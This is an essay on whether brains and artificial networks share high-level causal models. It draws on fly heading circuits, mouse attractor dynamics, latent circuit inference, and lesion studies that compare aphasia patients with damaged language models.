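Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, built a model without training it on any activity or behaviour. They started from the wiring diagram of an adult fly's central brain, with more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, and gave every neuron the same simple rules. Incoming spikes raise or lower a neuron's voltage, the voltage leaks back towards rest, and the neuron fires when the voltage reaches a threshold. The number of synapses sets the strength of each connection,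 and the sending neuron's predicted transmitter determines whether the connection excites or inhibits. The effect of a single synapse was the only free parameter.

The team concentrated on feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. Activating the sugar-sensing neurons in the model made MN9 fire every time. After the researchers shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 fired in only 1 of 100 simulations.

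In a broader test, they used light to activate 106 types of neuron in real flies, one type at a time, and activated the same types in the model. They counted the model as predicting a movement if MN9 fired at all, and counted a neuron type as producing the movement in real flies if any of the ten flies tested lifted the segment.

| | Flies moved | Flies did not move |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted movement | 10 | 1 |
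| Model predicted no movement | 4 | 91 |

The model was right for 101 of the 106 types (95%). However, most types do not move the proboscis, so always predicting "no movement" would have been right for 92 of the 106 (87%). More impressively, 10 of the model's 11 predictions of movement were correct, though it missed 4 of the 14 types that caused movement.

Shiu and colleagues report an overall success rate of 91% for 164 predictions, or 84% without this screen. The 84% is the fairer figure, but these are still yes-or-no predictions that ignore the size of an effect. In the silencing tests, for example, they predicted that a neuron was necessary if switching it off in the model cut MN9's firing by more than 20%, and counted the prediction as confirmed if silencing the neuron made significantly fewer flies extend the proboscis. For responses to water, the tests confirmed five of the six neuron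 types predicted to be necessary and four of the five predicted to be unnecessary.

Some of the model's predictions contradicted what researchers expected. Earlier work suggested that one class of taste neurons, Ir94e, attracts flies to weak salt. In the model, activating these neurons suppressed MN9 when the sugar signal was weak but not when it was strong. When the team then activated them in real flies, fewer flies extended the proboscis to dilute sugar, but the response to concentrated sugar persisted. This is a good test because the model predicted both the effect and a condition under which it should disappear before the experiment was done.

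The model failed to predict that activating a cell type called Phantom makes real flies extend the proboscis. Phantom probably works by inhibiting a neuron that would otherwise hold the movement back, but every neuron in the model is silent until something drives it, so an inhibitory neuron activated on its own has no activity to reduce. The model also failed on a cell type that seems to act through slower chemical signals, which the wiring diagram does not show. In the worm, such signals are part of the reason wiring predicts the effects of stimulation so poorly.

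### A causal model of the animal

When a fitted network correctly predicts interventions that weren't used to build it, we learn most directly about the animal. In terms of causal abstraction, Cowley and colleagues' network is a candidate for the high-level model. Each of its 23 units is a variable that stands for the combined activity of all the neurons of one type, and silencing that type in the fly corresponds to setting the variable to zero. If the network's predictions hold, it is a causal abstraction of part of the fly's brain, and is far more detailed than most models people write by hand.

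The fly and the network then share a high-level model in a trivial sense, because any system is a causal abstraction of itself. But the network was fitted to agree with the fly; it did not learn to court and reach the fly's solution independently. The same is true of the networks fitted to mice and, more obviously, of the model copied from the fly's wiring. Their success therefore cannot support the contravariance principle, which says that a hard task has few solutions.

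Fitted networks could still help test whether brains and artificial networks share a computation, because they supply the causal model that most comparisons lack. Suppose further silencing experiments confirmed that a male fly combines two variables, the female's apparent size and her direction, and uses the first mainly to set his speed and the second to turn. Researchers could then fix this model and train a different network, without any fly data, to follow a moving target in the same images. If they found activity in that network that represented each variable, they could set the two variables separately and together and check whether speed and turning changed as they do in the fly. They would also need to repeat the search in an untrained copy of the network to learn whether a match came from the task or merely from the network's design.

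## Attractor models tested in animals and in trained networks

Attractor models are high-level models with only one or two variables and a simple rule for how these change over time, which makes them far smaller than the 23-unit network that Cowley and colleagues fitted to courting flies. Some of them describe both recordings from animals and networks that learned a task without any neural data, so they are the strongest candidates for a shared high-level model. They also make specific predictions about how activity will change after an experimenter moves it to a different state.

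### Points, lines and rings

An attractor is a set of states that a system moves towards from nearby, and a point attractor is a single such state. For example, 0 is a point attractor for a variable that halves at every step. If an experimenter pushes the variable to 4, it goes to 2, then 1, then 0.5, and the effect of the push soon fades. In a system with two point attractors, a small push also fades, but a large one can move the system to the other attractor.

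A line attractor is a continuous line of resting states. Nearby activity has a position along the line and a distance from it. Suppose the distance halves at every step and the position doesn't change. If a push moves activity from a point on the line to 4 units further along and 4 units away from it, then three steps later the activity is 0.5 units from the line but still 4 units further along. The system therefore retains the part of a push that runs along the line and loses the rest. A ring attractor is a line attractor that closes on itself, which suits a variable such as direction, where 360° is the same as 0°.

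The Simons Foundation's *How the Brain Holds On to Working Memory* (2019) compares neural activity to a ball. On flat ground the ball stays where it is placed, while in a landscape with two valleys it rolls into one of them. Recordings may not distinguish these landscapes, because an outside input could be holding or moving the ball. An experimenter can distinguish them by briefly pushing the ball and watching where it goes afterwards.

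### Moving a fly's sense of heading

An animal can keep track of its heading in the dark by adding up its turns. The simplest model of this is

θ(*t* + 1) = θ(*t*) + *g*ω(*t*),

where θ is the heading, ω is the turning speed in degrees per time step, and *g* is a gain. With *g* = 1, three steps at 10° take the heading from 90° to 120°. With *g* = 0.8, they take it to 114°.

If an experimenter moves an animal's internal heading from 90° to 200° while the animal is still, the model predicts that the heading will stay at 200° until the animal turns. If the animal then turns by 30°, the heading should move to 230°. Other models make different predictions.

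| Model | After the push, before any turn | After a turn of 30° |
|---|---|---|
| Ring attractor that adds up turns (*g* = 1) | 200° | 230° |
| Ring attractor that ignores turns (*g* = 0) | 200° | 200° |
| Copy of a heading stored elsewhere | 90° | 120° |
| Eight point attractors, 45° apart | 180° | 180° or 225°, depending on how fast the animal turns |

Fruit flies are well suited to this test because their heading neurons, called E-PG neurons, lie in a ring. Their activity forms a single bump that moves round the ring as the fly turns. In *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain*, Kim, Rouault and colleagues (2017) tethered flies so that they could beat their wings but not turn, and rotated the scene around them to match the turns they attempted. For 13 flies, the team switched off the scene and shone a laser for about a second on one of eight places on the ring.

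A new bump of activity formed where the laser stimulated the neurons, and the old one faded. After the laser was turned off, the new bump settled at a natural height, then stayed in place for several seconds or drifted slowly away. If the bump only copied a heading stored elsewhere, it should have returned to its old position. In a circuit where neurons compete and the strongest wins, the bump should sometimes have vanished and reappeared somewhere distant, but it moved only gradually. A ring attractor allows this drift because noise can push the bump along the ring and nothing pushes it back.

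Kim and colleagues also lit two places on the ring at once. Above a certain laser power at the second place, the bump at the first always disappeared, which suggests that the neurons suppress one another. They also measured how much power made the bump jump by 90° and by 180°. The difference was not significant (*p* = 0.10). This favoured a circuit where neurons excite only their near neighbours over one where excitation spreads broadly round the ring.

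These results are good evidence that the ring holds a heading, but they don't show that it adds up turns. In tethered flies flying in darkness, the bump seldom followed the fly's attempts to turn, possibly because tethering removes feedback from the halteres, small organs that sense rotation. The gain was therefore close to zero in the condition in which the team moved the bump. In walking flies, the bump does follow turns in the dark.

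*Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila* reports an experiment that comes closer to testing the whole rule. The experimenters injected ATP, which excited neurons called PEN1 and made the bump jump. They analysed only trials in which the bump had been steady beforehand, suggesting that the fly was walking straight towards a goal. The fly then typically turned in the direction that would move the bump back, and in 40% of trials the turn returned the bump to its original position. The bump rarely jumped in flies without the genetic modification that made these neurons sensitive to ATP.

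The flies behaved as though they were facing a new direction, so the bump affects steering. The bump's return also fits the idea that it updates from wherever the experimenter puts it. A stricter test would plot how far the bump moves against how far the fly turns in darkness, and check that the slope *g* is the same before and after a jump. The 40% figure does not give this slope.

### Networks trained to track heading

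In *Emergence of functional and structural properties of the head direction system*, Cueva, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent network of 100 units to do what the heading model describes. The network received its starting heading and then a turning speed every 25 milliseconds, and it had to report its current heading throughout. Its connections started out random, and the training used no animal recordings.

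The trained network had 88 active units of two kinds. Compass units responded to heading and hardly at all to turning speed. Shifter units responded to both, one set preferring clockwise turns and the other anticlockwise. Compass units excited other compass units with similar preferred headings and inhibited those with opposite ones, much as Kim and colleagues had inferred for the fly. Each set of shifters excited compass units slightly further round in its preferred turning direction, which resembles the fly's known wiring. Before training, the units showed no clear tuning of this kind, so the resemblance came from learning the task.

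Cueva and colleagues then cut groups of connections while the network ran. When they cut the output of the compass units, the bump dissolved, and it formed again when they restored the connections. Cutting the output of the clockwise shifters made the bump drift anticlockwise even at zero turning speed, which suggests that the clockwise and anticlockwise shifters normally cancel each other out. When the team cut the output of both sets, the bump stayed still. During turns, cutting only the clockwise shifters' output impaired clockwise rotation and sped up anticlockwise rotation. This fits an earlier finding that inhibiting the corresponding neurons in flies impairs their tracking of heading.

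None of these perturbations moved the bump to a new heading while leaving the connections intact, so they do not match the experiment of Kim and colleagues. The team started the network at different headings, but only through its normal input. A later network may have been tested in the matching way.

The missing experiment would be easy to run. A researcher would excite a few compass units near 200° for about 40 time steps, or one second, at zero turning speed, and check that the old bump disappears and the new one keeps its place and natural height. The researcher would then supply turning speeds and compare the reported heading with 200° plus the sum of the turns. This would be more informative than replacing the activity of all 100 units with a recording from a run at 200°, which would be as uninformative as replacing a whole layer of a feedforward network. The matching experiment in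 flies would move the bump with light while the animal walks in the dark.

The network's task is to report its heading, θ, but θ is more than an "answer" variable because its value at one step also determines its value at the next. This is a substantive claim, since a network could instead recompute its heading from the whole sequence at every step, as the transformers in Grant's experiments did with counts. Such a network would give the right heading on every ordinary trial, but a heading that an experimenter inserted would be gone one step later. It would be a useful control for the missing experiment.

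### Holding a plan to lick left or right

Heading can take any value, but some tasks require an animal to remember only one of two options. Inagaki and colleagues (2019) studied mice that had to remember through a delay which direction to lick. Neurons in the anterior lateral motor cortex (ALM) stay active during the delay, and their activity predicts which way the mouse will lick. The team recorded from inside and outside single cells and disturbed the activity with brief pulses of light.

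Suppose that activity of +1 represents a plan to lick right and −1 a plan to lick left, and that a pulse moves the activity from +1 to 0.3. With a line attractor, the activity would stay at 0.3. With two point attractors, it would return to +1, but a stronger pulse that moved it to −0.2 would cause it to settle at −1, and the mouse should then lick left.

The mice followed the second pattern. After most disturbances, the activity recovered and continued toward its original end point. Occasionally it switched to the other end point, and the mouse then made the wrong movement. These switches are particularly valuable because they link the altered activity to the choice.

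One rival explanation is that each neuron keeps itself active without help from the others. Recordings made while the team injected current into single cells are evidence against this. According to the Simons Foundation, they showed no slowing of the cells' internal dynamics during the delay and no change in the number of spike bursts.

Another possibility is that a different area stores the plan and restores it in ALM. The one-sided silencing that Jazayeri and Afraz cite showed that the other hemisphere can restore a plan, so recovery alone doesn't show that the disturbed tissue contains the attractor. The attractor may belong to a loop through several areas. That would matter for a map of the brain but much less for a high-level model, which can assign one variable to neurons in many places.

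The activity in ALM also climbs during the delay, whereas activity that had settled at a stationary attractor would stay constant. *Embodied sensorimotor control*, a review of models of movement, lists three explanations: the activity could be moving along a continuous attractor, settling towards a discrete one, or following a discrete attractor driven by an outside input. The review concludes that the rapid recovery and the sudden switches favour the third explanation.

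ALM behaves differently in some tasks. In *Integrator dynamics in the cortico-basal ganglia loop for flexible motor timing*, mice had to learn when to lick, and the required delay varied. The experimenters recorded from ALM and the striatum, a structure deeper in the brain, and concluded that the two areas together act as an integrator whose slowly rising activity serves as an adjustable timer. A claim that a network shares ALM's attractor therefore has to specify the task.

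### Adding up pulses in the hypothalamus

Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, tested a line attractor in the hypothalamus of male mice by pushing neural activity both along the line and away from it. The neurons they studied are active during fights, and earlier analyses had suggested that the position of this activity along a line reflects how aggressive the mouse is. A mouse cannot fight while its head is fixed under a microscope, but it can watch other mice fight. About 70% of the neurons that contributed to the line did so both when the mouse fought and when it watched.

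The team fitted a statistical model to the neural activity of each mouse as it watched a fight. The model had a slow direction along the line and a fast direction across it. The team removed the other mice, picked the five neurons that contributed most to one of these directions, and stimulated them with two-second pulses of light, 20 seconds apart.

In eight mice, the effects of pulses to the neurons for the slow direction added up. Activity decayed slowly after each pulse without returning to its starting level, so the next pulse raised it further, until it levelled off after the third. In seven mice, pulses to the neurons for the fast direction had only a brief effect. When the team moved the activity up the line and then pushed it sideways, it returned to its new position on the line. Stimulating neurons that belonged to neither direction produced no activity in either.

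The line is leaky. Activity along it decays with a time constant somewhere between 50 and 200 seconds. With a time constant of 100 seconds, 82% of a pulse's effect would remain after 20 seconds, so three pulses of size 1, given 20 seconds apart, would produce peaks of 1, 1.82 and 2.49. Over a few minutes the activity would fall back towards its starting level, so this is a line attractor only over shorter periods.

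Vinograd and colleagues stimulated the hypothalamus with light when there was no fight to watch, and the activity still outlasted the light. This is evidence against the hypothalamus merely following a slowly changing signal from elsewhere. Untargeted neurons for the slow direction also accumulated the pulses, even when the team excluded all those within 50 micrometres of a target. The neurons therefore seem to influence one another, rather than each stimulated cell just keeping itself active. In eight mice, the strength of this influence accounted for 87% of the variation in how slowly the activity decayed. It did not predict how quickly activity rose during a fight, so the rise may depend on outside input.

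The persistence may also come largely from slow chemical signals. By the earlier formula for self-excitation, τ/(1 − *a*), a circuit with signals that last 0.1 seconds would have to feed back a fraction *a* = 0.999 of its activity to reach a time constant of 100 seconds. If *a* fell to 0.989, the time constant would drop to about 9 seconds. With signals that last 20 seconds, *a* need only be 0.8, and a fall to 0.79 would still leave a time constant of about 95 seconds. In simulations by Vinograd and colleagues, networks with fast signals could not add up the pulses at the density of connections they had estimated. This supports a role for slow signals, but only by inference from models, since they did not measure the chemical signals in these experiments.

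The stimulation caused no obvious change in behaviour, and a head-fixed mouse could not have attacked anyway. The experiment therefore tests how activity changes over time, but not whether its position on the line makes a mouse more aggressive. In *Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor*, the experimenters briefly silenced neurons in the same region in freely moving females. Activity left the line and then returned to the nearest resting point, wherever on the line it had been. A model fitted to the same animals' recordings, excluding the silencing and the 20 seconds after it, predicted the path of the return.

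### Several solutions to one task

If every network that learned a task developed the same attractor, finding it in an animal would be less surprising, and we might learn more about the task than about the networks or the animal. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained many recurrent networks with different designs on three tasks. They compared the networks' activity patterns and their fixed points, which are states where the activity stays unless disturbed.

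The geometry of the activity varied considerably with the type of network and its nonlinear function, but the arrangement of the fixed points varied far less. Two networks can differ in geometry even when their fixed points are arranged in the same way. For example, suppose two networks each represent heading on a ring. One ring is a circle of radius 1, so north and south are 2 apart, as are east and west. The other is an ellipse on which north and south are 6 apart and east and west are 2 apart. Representational similarity analysis would count the rings as different, although both networks might update heading by the same rule. A score based on distances can therefore miss a shared high-level model.

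The method can compare only networks with the same number of fixed points, and the vast majority of the trained networks met this condition. Networks that solved an integration task in broadly the same way still differed in how many dimensions of activity they used.

A network's training also affects its solution. Cueva and colleagues found that networks trained on slow turns developed more compass units, while those trained on fast turns developed more shifter-like units. All these networks track heading, but a model detailed enough to include both kinds of unit would have to describe the slow-turn and fast-turn networks differently.

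In other tasks, behaviour also varies. *Diverse and flexible behavioral strategies arise in recurrent neural networks* reports that networks trained to combine evidence from several senses developed different strategies. It also notes that individual rats use different strategies for context-dependent decisions, even when they perform about equally well. Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024) examine the same kind of variation in neural computation in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*.

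Such differences are a problem for any comparison with "the brain". Suppose half the rats in a group suppress irrelevant information early and the other half ignore it later. Their averaged neural data might resemble neither method, so a network that matched the average might not match any rat. Researchers should therefore test for a shared model one animal and one network at a time, because a network that shares a model with one rat may not share it with another.

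### A circuit with named variables

Langdon and Engel (2025), in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, look for a high-level model that is more specific than an attractor. In their task, a cue indicates whether the subject should respond to the colour or the motion of dots, so the correct choice for the same dots can be left or right.

They trained a recurrent network with 50 units on this task, then fitted a circuit with just eight nodes to the network's activity and choices. Two nodes stand for the context, two for the colours, two for the directions of motion and two for the choices. If *x* is the activity of the nodes and *y* that of the units, then

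*y* = *Qx*,  d*x*/d*t* = −*x* + *f*(*w*_rec *x* + *w*_in *u*).

Here *Q* is a table of how strongly each unit takes part in each node, *u* is the input, *w*_in specifies which nodes the input reaches, *w*_rec holds the connections between nodes, and *f* replaces negative values with zero. In terms of causal abstraction, *Q* is the mapping and the small circuit is the high-level model. The circuit accounted for 96% of the variance in activity that the team had not used to fit it.

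In this circuit, the colour cue inhibits the motion nodes and the motion cue inhibits the colour nodes, so the irrelevant information never reaches the choice. Langdon and Engel tested this by changing the network's connections. To weaken a connection from node *j* to node *i* by an amount δ, they change each connection between units by δ times the product of the sending unit's weight in node *j* and the receiving unit's weight in node *i*. If one unit has a weight of 0.8 in the colour-cue node and another has 0.6 in a motion node, the connection from the first to the second changes by 0.48δ. Weakening the inhibition of motion should let motion influence the network's choices when the task is to judge colour. Langdon and Engel report that such changes to the network's connections and activity affected its choices as the small circuit predicted. These tests provide evidence beyond the fit,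 because the method never used the network's connections to find the circuit.

Langdon and Engel also fitted a latent circuit to recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys doing the same task, and found a similar suppression of irrelevant information. Earlier analyses of these recordings had found very little suppression. They argue that the earlier methods can pick out activity that correlates with a stimulus but has no influence on behaviour.

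This is one of the closest approaches to a shared high-level model in work on task-trained networks, because one circuit with named variables describes both systems. But the circuit has passed an intervention test only in the network. Nobody can alter thousands of a monkey's synapses in a chosen pattern, so a test on the monkey would have to change its neural activity instead. An experimenter could stimulate the pattern for "motion to the right" while the monkey judges colour, and again while it judges motion. If the cue works by suppressing the motion nodes, the added activity should fade quickly when the monkey judges colour and bias its choice when it judges motion. If irrelevant motion instead stays active and the choice neurons ignore it, the pattern should persist in both tasks.

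### Algorithm or family resemblance

"Line attractor" alone is too broad to count as an algorithm. Researchers have proposed line attractors for aggression and mating in the hypothalamus, and *Cell-type-specific population dynamics of diverse reward computations* proposes one for reward in the habenula, another deep brain structure. Gonçalves, Arrenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Optogenetic perturbations reveal the dynamics of an oculomotor integrator*, studied the system that keeps a fish's eyes still between movements. They found that a range of line-attractor models was available for it, with different balances of excitation and inhibition. Finding a line attractor in both a network and a brain rules out some alternatives, but the two could still be keeping track of different quantities.

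The attractor label describes an algorithm only once we say what the variable represents, what changes it, by how much, and what depends on it. The heading model specifies the first three, and results from walking flies suggest the fourth, that the fly turns until its heading matches its goal. If the gain *g* is 1 in a network and 0.8 in a fly, the two belong to the same family of models, but no single model with a fixed *g* describes both. The ALM model, with its two end points, specifies less because the planned direction is almost the answer, but it adds a claim about how a plan recovers from a disturbance.

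By this standard, heading is the best case so far, but it is incomplete. Experimenters have set an internal variable in flies, and the network developed its solution without anyone copying it from a fly. If both passed the missing test, they would share the rule θ(*t* + 1) = θ(*t*) + *g*ω(*t*), which excludes a system that recomputes its heading from scratch at each step.

The fly and the network might still carry out the rule differently, and Cueva and colleagues' lesions suggest a test. Their network turns the bump with two opposed sets of shifters that both stay active at rest. If the fly does the same, silencing its shifters for one direction while the fly stands still in the dark should make the bump drift in the opposite direction. If the bump stays put, the fly and the network share the rule for heading but not this way of applying it.

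## Lesions in patients and in networks

Cueva and colleagues worked out what the shifter units in their heading network do by cutting the units' connections. Neurologists have long studied the brain in a similar way, by examining which abilities people lose and which they keep after a stroke or an injury. They cannot choose the damage, but their patients, unlike flies and mice, can read and speak. Researchers have recently begun to damage artificial language networks and compare the resulting errors with those of patients.

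### Dissociations and separate components

Suppose a neurologist asks two people who have had strokes in different parts of the brain to read concrete words such as "chair" and abstract words such as "truth".

| | Concrete words read correctly | Abstract words read correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 90% | 40% |
| Patient B | 40% | 90% |

Patient A's results on their own are a single dissociation, in which damage impairs one task and largely spares another. Abstract words may simply be harder, in which case any damage would affect them first. Patient B rules out this explanation by finding abstract words easier. The two patients together make a double dissociation, and neuropsychologists have traditionally reasoned from it as follows:

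- Each patient is worse at a different task, so neither task is merely a harder version of the other.
- Damage that impairs only one task must have hit a part that only this task uses.
- Healthy readers therefore have one component for concrete words and another for abstract words.

McClelland and Lupyan, in their *Commentary on Thomas*, call this the standard logic of neuropsychological interpretation and argue that researchers cannot apply it uncritically to any disorder. If the logic were sound, the same double dissociation in patients and in a network would be good evidence that the brain and the network divide the work in the same way.

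### A reading network that makes mixed errors

People with deep dyslexia, a reading disorder caused by brain damage, may read "river" as "ocean". Plaut and Shallice (1993), in *Deep Dyslexia*, list several other symptoms, including visual errors, such as reading "cat" as "cot", and better reading of concrete words than abstract ones. Virtually all known patients have this combination. If each symptom came from damage to a separate component, each of these patients would need several injuries at once.

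Hinton and Shallice (1991) showed that a single injury could explain both visual and semantic reading errors. They trained a recurrent network to turn a word's spelling into its meaning, represented as a pattern of features such as "is alive" or "has legs". Connections from the spelling units produce a rough first meaning. Feedback connections then pull it towards the nearest learned meaning, so each word's meaning is a point attractor. When they removed some of the connections, the network made both kinds of error, wherever the damage was.

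A simplified example shows why. Along one line through the space of meanings, the attractor for "cot" is at 0, the attractor for "cat" is at 10, and the border between them is at 5. Words with similar spellings tend to start close together, so the intact network might start "cot" at 4 and "cat" at 6. Damage to the early connections might move the starting point for "cat" to 4.5, and the network would then settle on "cot". Damage to the feedback might instead move the border to 6.5, with the same result. Meanings vary in many directions, and "cat" borders on "dog" in another direction, so either kind of damage can also cause a semantic error.

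The same account covers people without brain damage. *Attractor dynamics in word recognition* reports that they make both visual and semantic errors when trying to recognise degraded words, and that a network of this kind makes both types of error when its input is degraded as well as when it is lesioned. This is useful support for the account because healthy readers' errors cannot be a result of recovery from injury.

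### A double dissociation without dedicated parts

Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, reproduced the pattern of patients A and B in a network with no separate components for concrete and abstract words. McClelland and Lupyan explain that the concrete words had more semantic features, so they benefited more from the recurrent connections and depended less on the feedforward ones. Damage to the feedforward connections mainly impaired abstract words, and damage to the recurrent connections mainly impaired concrete words.

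To see how this can happen, suppose the network reads a word correctly if the two sets of connections together give that word at least 5 units of support.

| | Feedforward support | Recurrent support | Total after losing 80% of feedforward support | Total after losing 80% of recurrent support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete word | 3 | 6 | 6.6 (correct) | 4.2 (wrong) |
| Abstract word | 6 | 3 | 4.2 (wrong) | 6.6 (correct) |

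Every word uses both sets of connections, yet each lesion impairs only one kind of word. Damage that impairs a single task therefore need not have hit a part that only this task uses. The dissociation does reflect a real difference between the two sets of connections, but they differ in how they process a word's meaning, so labelling them "concrete" and "abstract" would be wrong.

A double dissociation may not even require two different parts. Juola and Plunkett, in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, produced apparent double dissociations in a network with a single route and attributed them to the two tails of a bell curve. Suppose 1,000 randomly damaged copies of a network do equally well on two tasks on average, and the differences between each copy's two scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. About 23 copies will be at least 20 points better at the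 first task, and about 23 will be at least 20 points better at the second. If researchers published only one copy from each tail, the pair would look like a double dissociation. Researchers can guard against this by reporting every patient they test.

Lesion evidence is still useful despite these objections, but it needs a different kind of argument. Chater holds that researchers must judge each deficit on its merits and alongside other evidence, and he points out that even a single dissociation can be informative. For example, some people with phonological dyslexia read familiar words well but struggle with made-up ones. Certain connectionist models of reading have difficulty explaining this pattern, so it is evidence against them, and researchers can use it without inferring a list of components.

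### The Donkey Kong transistor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried the lesion method on a system whose workings engineers already understand. They simulated a processor that ran old video games, removed one transistor at a time, and checked whether each game would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped every game. Removing some of the others stopped only one game, such as Donkey Kong, which might lead a researcher to conclude that those transistors are specific to that game.

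Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading" because the transistors carry out simple functions, such as adding binary digits, that are not specific to any game. Suppose one transistor carries a 1 to the next column during addition. Without it, a game that never needs to carry while starting up will still start, but a game that does need to carry will not. A correct high-level model of the processor would have a variable for the carried digit but none for Donkey Kong. The lesions identified transistors that a game needs, but labeling those transistors by game reflects which games the experimenters chose to test.

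One reply is that this was a poor use of lesions. Whether a game starts is a crude measure, and recording which sums came out wrong would have pointed to the adder. Testing many more games would also have shown that the transistor was not dedicated to one of them. Another reply is that a stroke destroys millions of neighbouring cells, which often do similar work, so it is more like removing a whole adder than a single transistor. But removing a whole adder might still stop some games and not others. It is better to set the carried digit to 0 or 1 and check that the sum changes accordingly.

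### Face units and language units

Dobs and colleagues (2022) trained a single vision network to recognise both faces and objects. Removing the units that mattered most for faces impaired face recognition more than object recognition, and removing those that mattered most for objects did the reverse. Nobody had built this separation into the network. Patients show the same double dissociation: some lose the ability to recognise faces but not objects, and a few have the opposite problem. This suggests that a system that has to do both tasks well benefits from dividing the work, but it does not show how either system recognises a face. By Plaut's argument, the "face units" may do something that both tasks require but faces require more of, such as detecting slight differences in shape.

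AlKhamissi and colleagues (2024) used a localizer to look for language units in large language models. Neuroscientists use this procedure to find a person's language areas by comparing brain activity under different conditions. According to *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025), removing the units the localizer identified significantly impaired the models on language tasks.

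*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) disputes that these units form a language network, because the effect could come from removing a few outlier neurons. It also warns that setting units to zero can impair a model for reasons unrelated to the units' importance, and criticises other searches for a language network for not checking that the damage was confined to language. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer* uses stricter comparisons. It tests units thought to support mathematics or reasoning about other people's thoughts, and compares removing them with removing random units and with removing the least active units.

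The method for choosing units can also change the conclusion. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026), the experimenters removed neurons selected for their importance to Chinese or to English from 17 language models. Removing the Chinese neurons hurt Chinese more than English in all 17, but removing the English neurons did not reliably hurt English more than Chinese. The sum of the two selectivity scores was still significantly positive in every model. This is weaker than a double dissociation, which requires both scores to be positive, since scores of 0.8 for Chinese and −0.1 for English would also give a positive sum. Ranking the neurons differently reversed the asymmetry between the languages.

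How consistently units respond is also a poor guide to how much a network depends on them. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports that removing the 1% of units most responsive to a point of grammar lowered accuracy by about 21% in the language model Gemma and 13% in Mistral. But accuracy did not fall most for the points of grammar to which the same units responded most consistently.

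### Damaged language models and people with aphasia

Aphasia is a loss of language after brain damage, most often from a stroke. People with Broca's aphasia speak with effort in short, ungrammatical phrases, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense.

In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026) compared 278 people with aphasia to LLaVA 1.6, a network that answers questions about images, on the same naming test. The test has 175 pictures and seven categories of response, including semantic errors ("corn" for peas), formal errors (a real word that sounds like the right one) and made-up words. The researchers added noise to the network's weights, one layer at a time. They tried 4,000 combinations of layer, share of units and noise level, each with 50 random seeds, and chose the best-fitting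 run for each patient. For 97.8% of patients, that run matched the patient's scores in at least six of the seven categories, within a tolerance based on how much people's scores vary when they take the test twice.

This figure depends heavily on choosing from 200,000 runs. When the researchers kept each patient's best combination and took the median result across the seeds, only 55.8% of patients still had a match that close. They also tested whether the network's errors in different categories are related in the same way as patients' errors. Five randomly drawn combinations included a match in six categories for 34.9% of patients, compared with 25.8% for five artificial profiles that had the same spread in each category but no relation between categories. The relation between categories therefore helps, but most of the matches found with five draws do not depend on it.

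The damage also differs from a stroke, which destroys connections without turning excitation into inhibition. Each affected weight is multiplied by 1 + ε, where ε is random noise with a standard deviation of 1.1 to 2, so between 18% and 31% of the affected weights change sign. Yang and colleagues claim that the outputs correspond, but not that the mechanisms do.

In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) looked at the errors from all their lesions instead of picking the best match for each patient. They lesioned five language models, each with about a billion parameters, by setting some or all of the weights to zero in one part of one layer each time. They used another language model, which earlier work had checked against experts, to score the lesioned models' outputs and 6,000 texts from AphasiaBank, a collection of speech from people with aphasia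 and healthy speakers.

| Symptom | AphasiaBank texts | Damaged models |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Difficulty finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |
| Drifting off topic | 31.6% | 39.4% |

Symptoms also occurred together much less in the models. In a subset that experts had labelled, 50 of 306 human texts and none of 255 model texts fitted a classical aphasia syndrome. The general difference between human and model texts remained when Roll and colleagues compared only narratives. However, the models always chose the most likely next word, which encourages loops. In a larger model, damage to a single layer also caused no detectable symptoms. Roll's and Yang's results are compatible, since a network's typical errors can be unlike a patient's even if a long search finds a close match.

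Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, tried to link a network's errors to brain regions. They fitted regressions that predict the damage in 24 regions from a patient's errors, then applied them to the errors of a damaged LLaVA. They compared each predicted lesion with the average lesion of the five patients whose errors were most like the network's. The predicted lesion matched these patients better than randomly chosen ones in 67% of the naming conditions and 68% of the sentence-completion conditions, though the median gain in correlation was only about 0.08.

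I doubt that this tells us much about the network. Both the predicted lesion and the comparison lesion come from patients, and the network supplies only a list of error rates. If errors predict lesions at all in people, an invented list within the patients' usual range should also beat chance. Running the procedure on invented lists would show whether the network adds anything. Fridriksson and colleagues recognise a related problem with their finding that semantic errors and sound errors point to different regions. The regressions may simply have learned that difference from the patients. Some of the researchers have financial interests in companies that hold patents on the method.

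Other researchers have looked for components linked to a particular type of aphasia. In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained two language models further on speech from people with Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia and identified the components that contributed most to this training. They then damaged these components, up to 2% of the total, in the original models. Scores on a text version of a clinical aphasia test fell further than after random damage of the same size. But components that matter for learning aphasic speech probably matter for learning any speech, so a fairer control would damage the components that contribute most to training on healthy speakers' speech.

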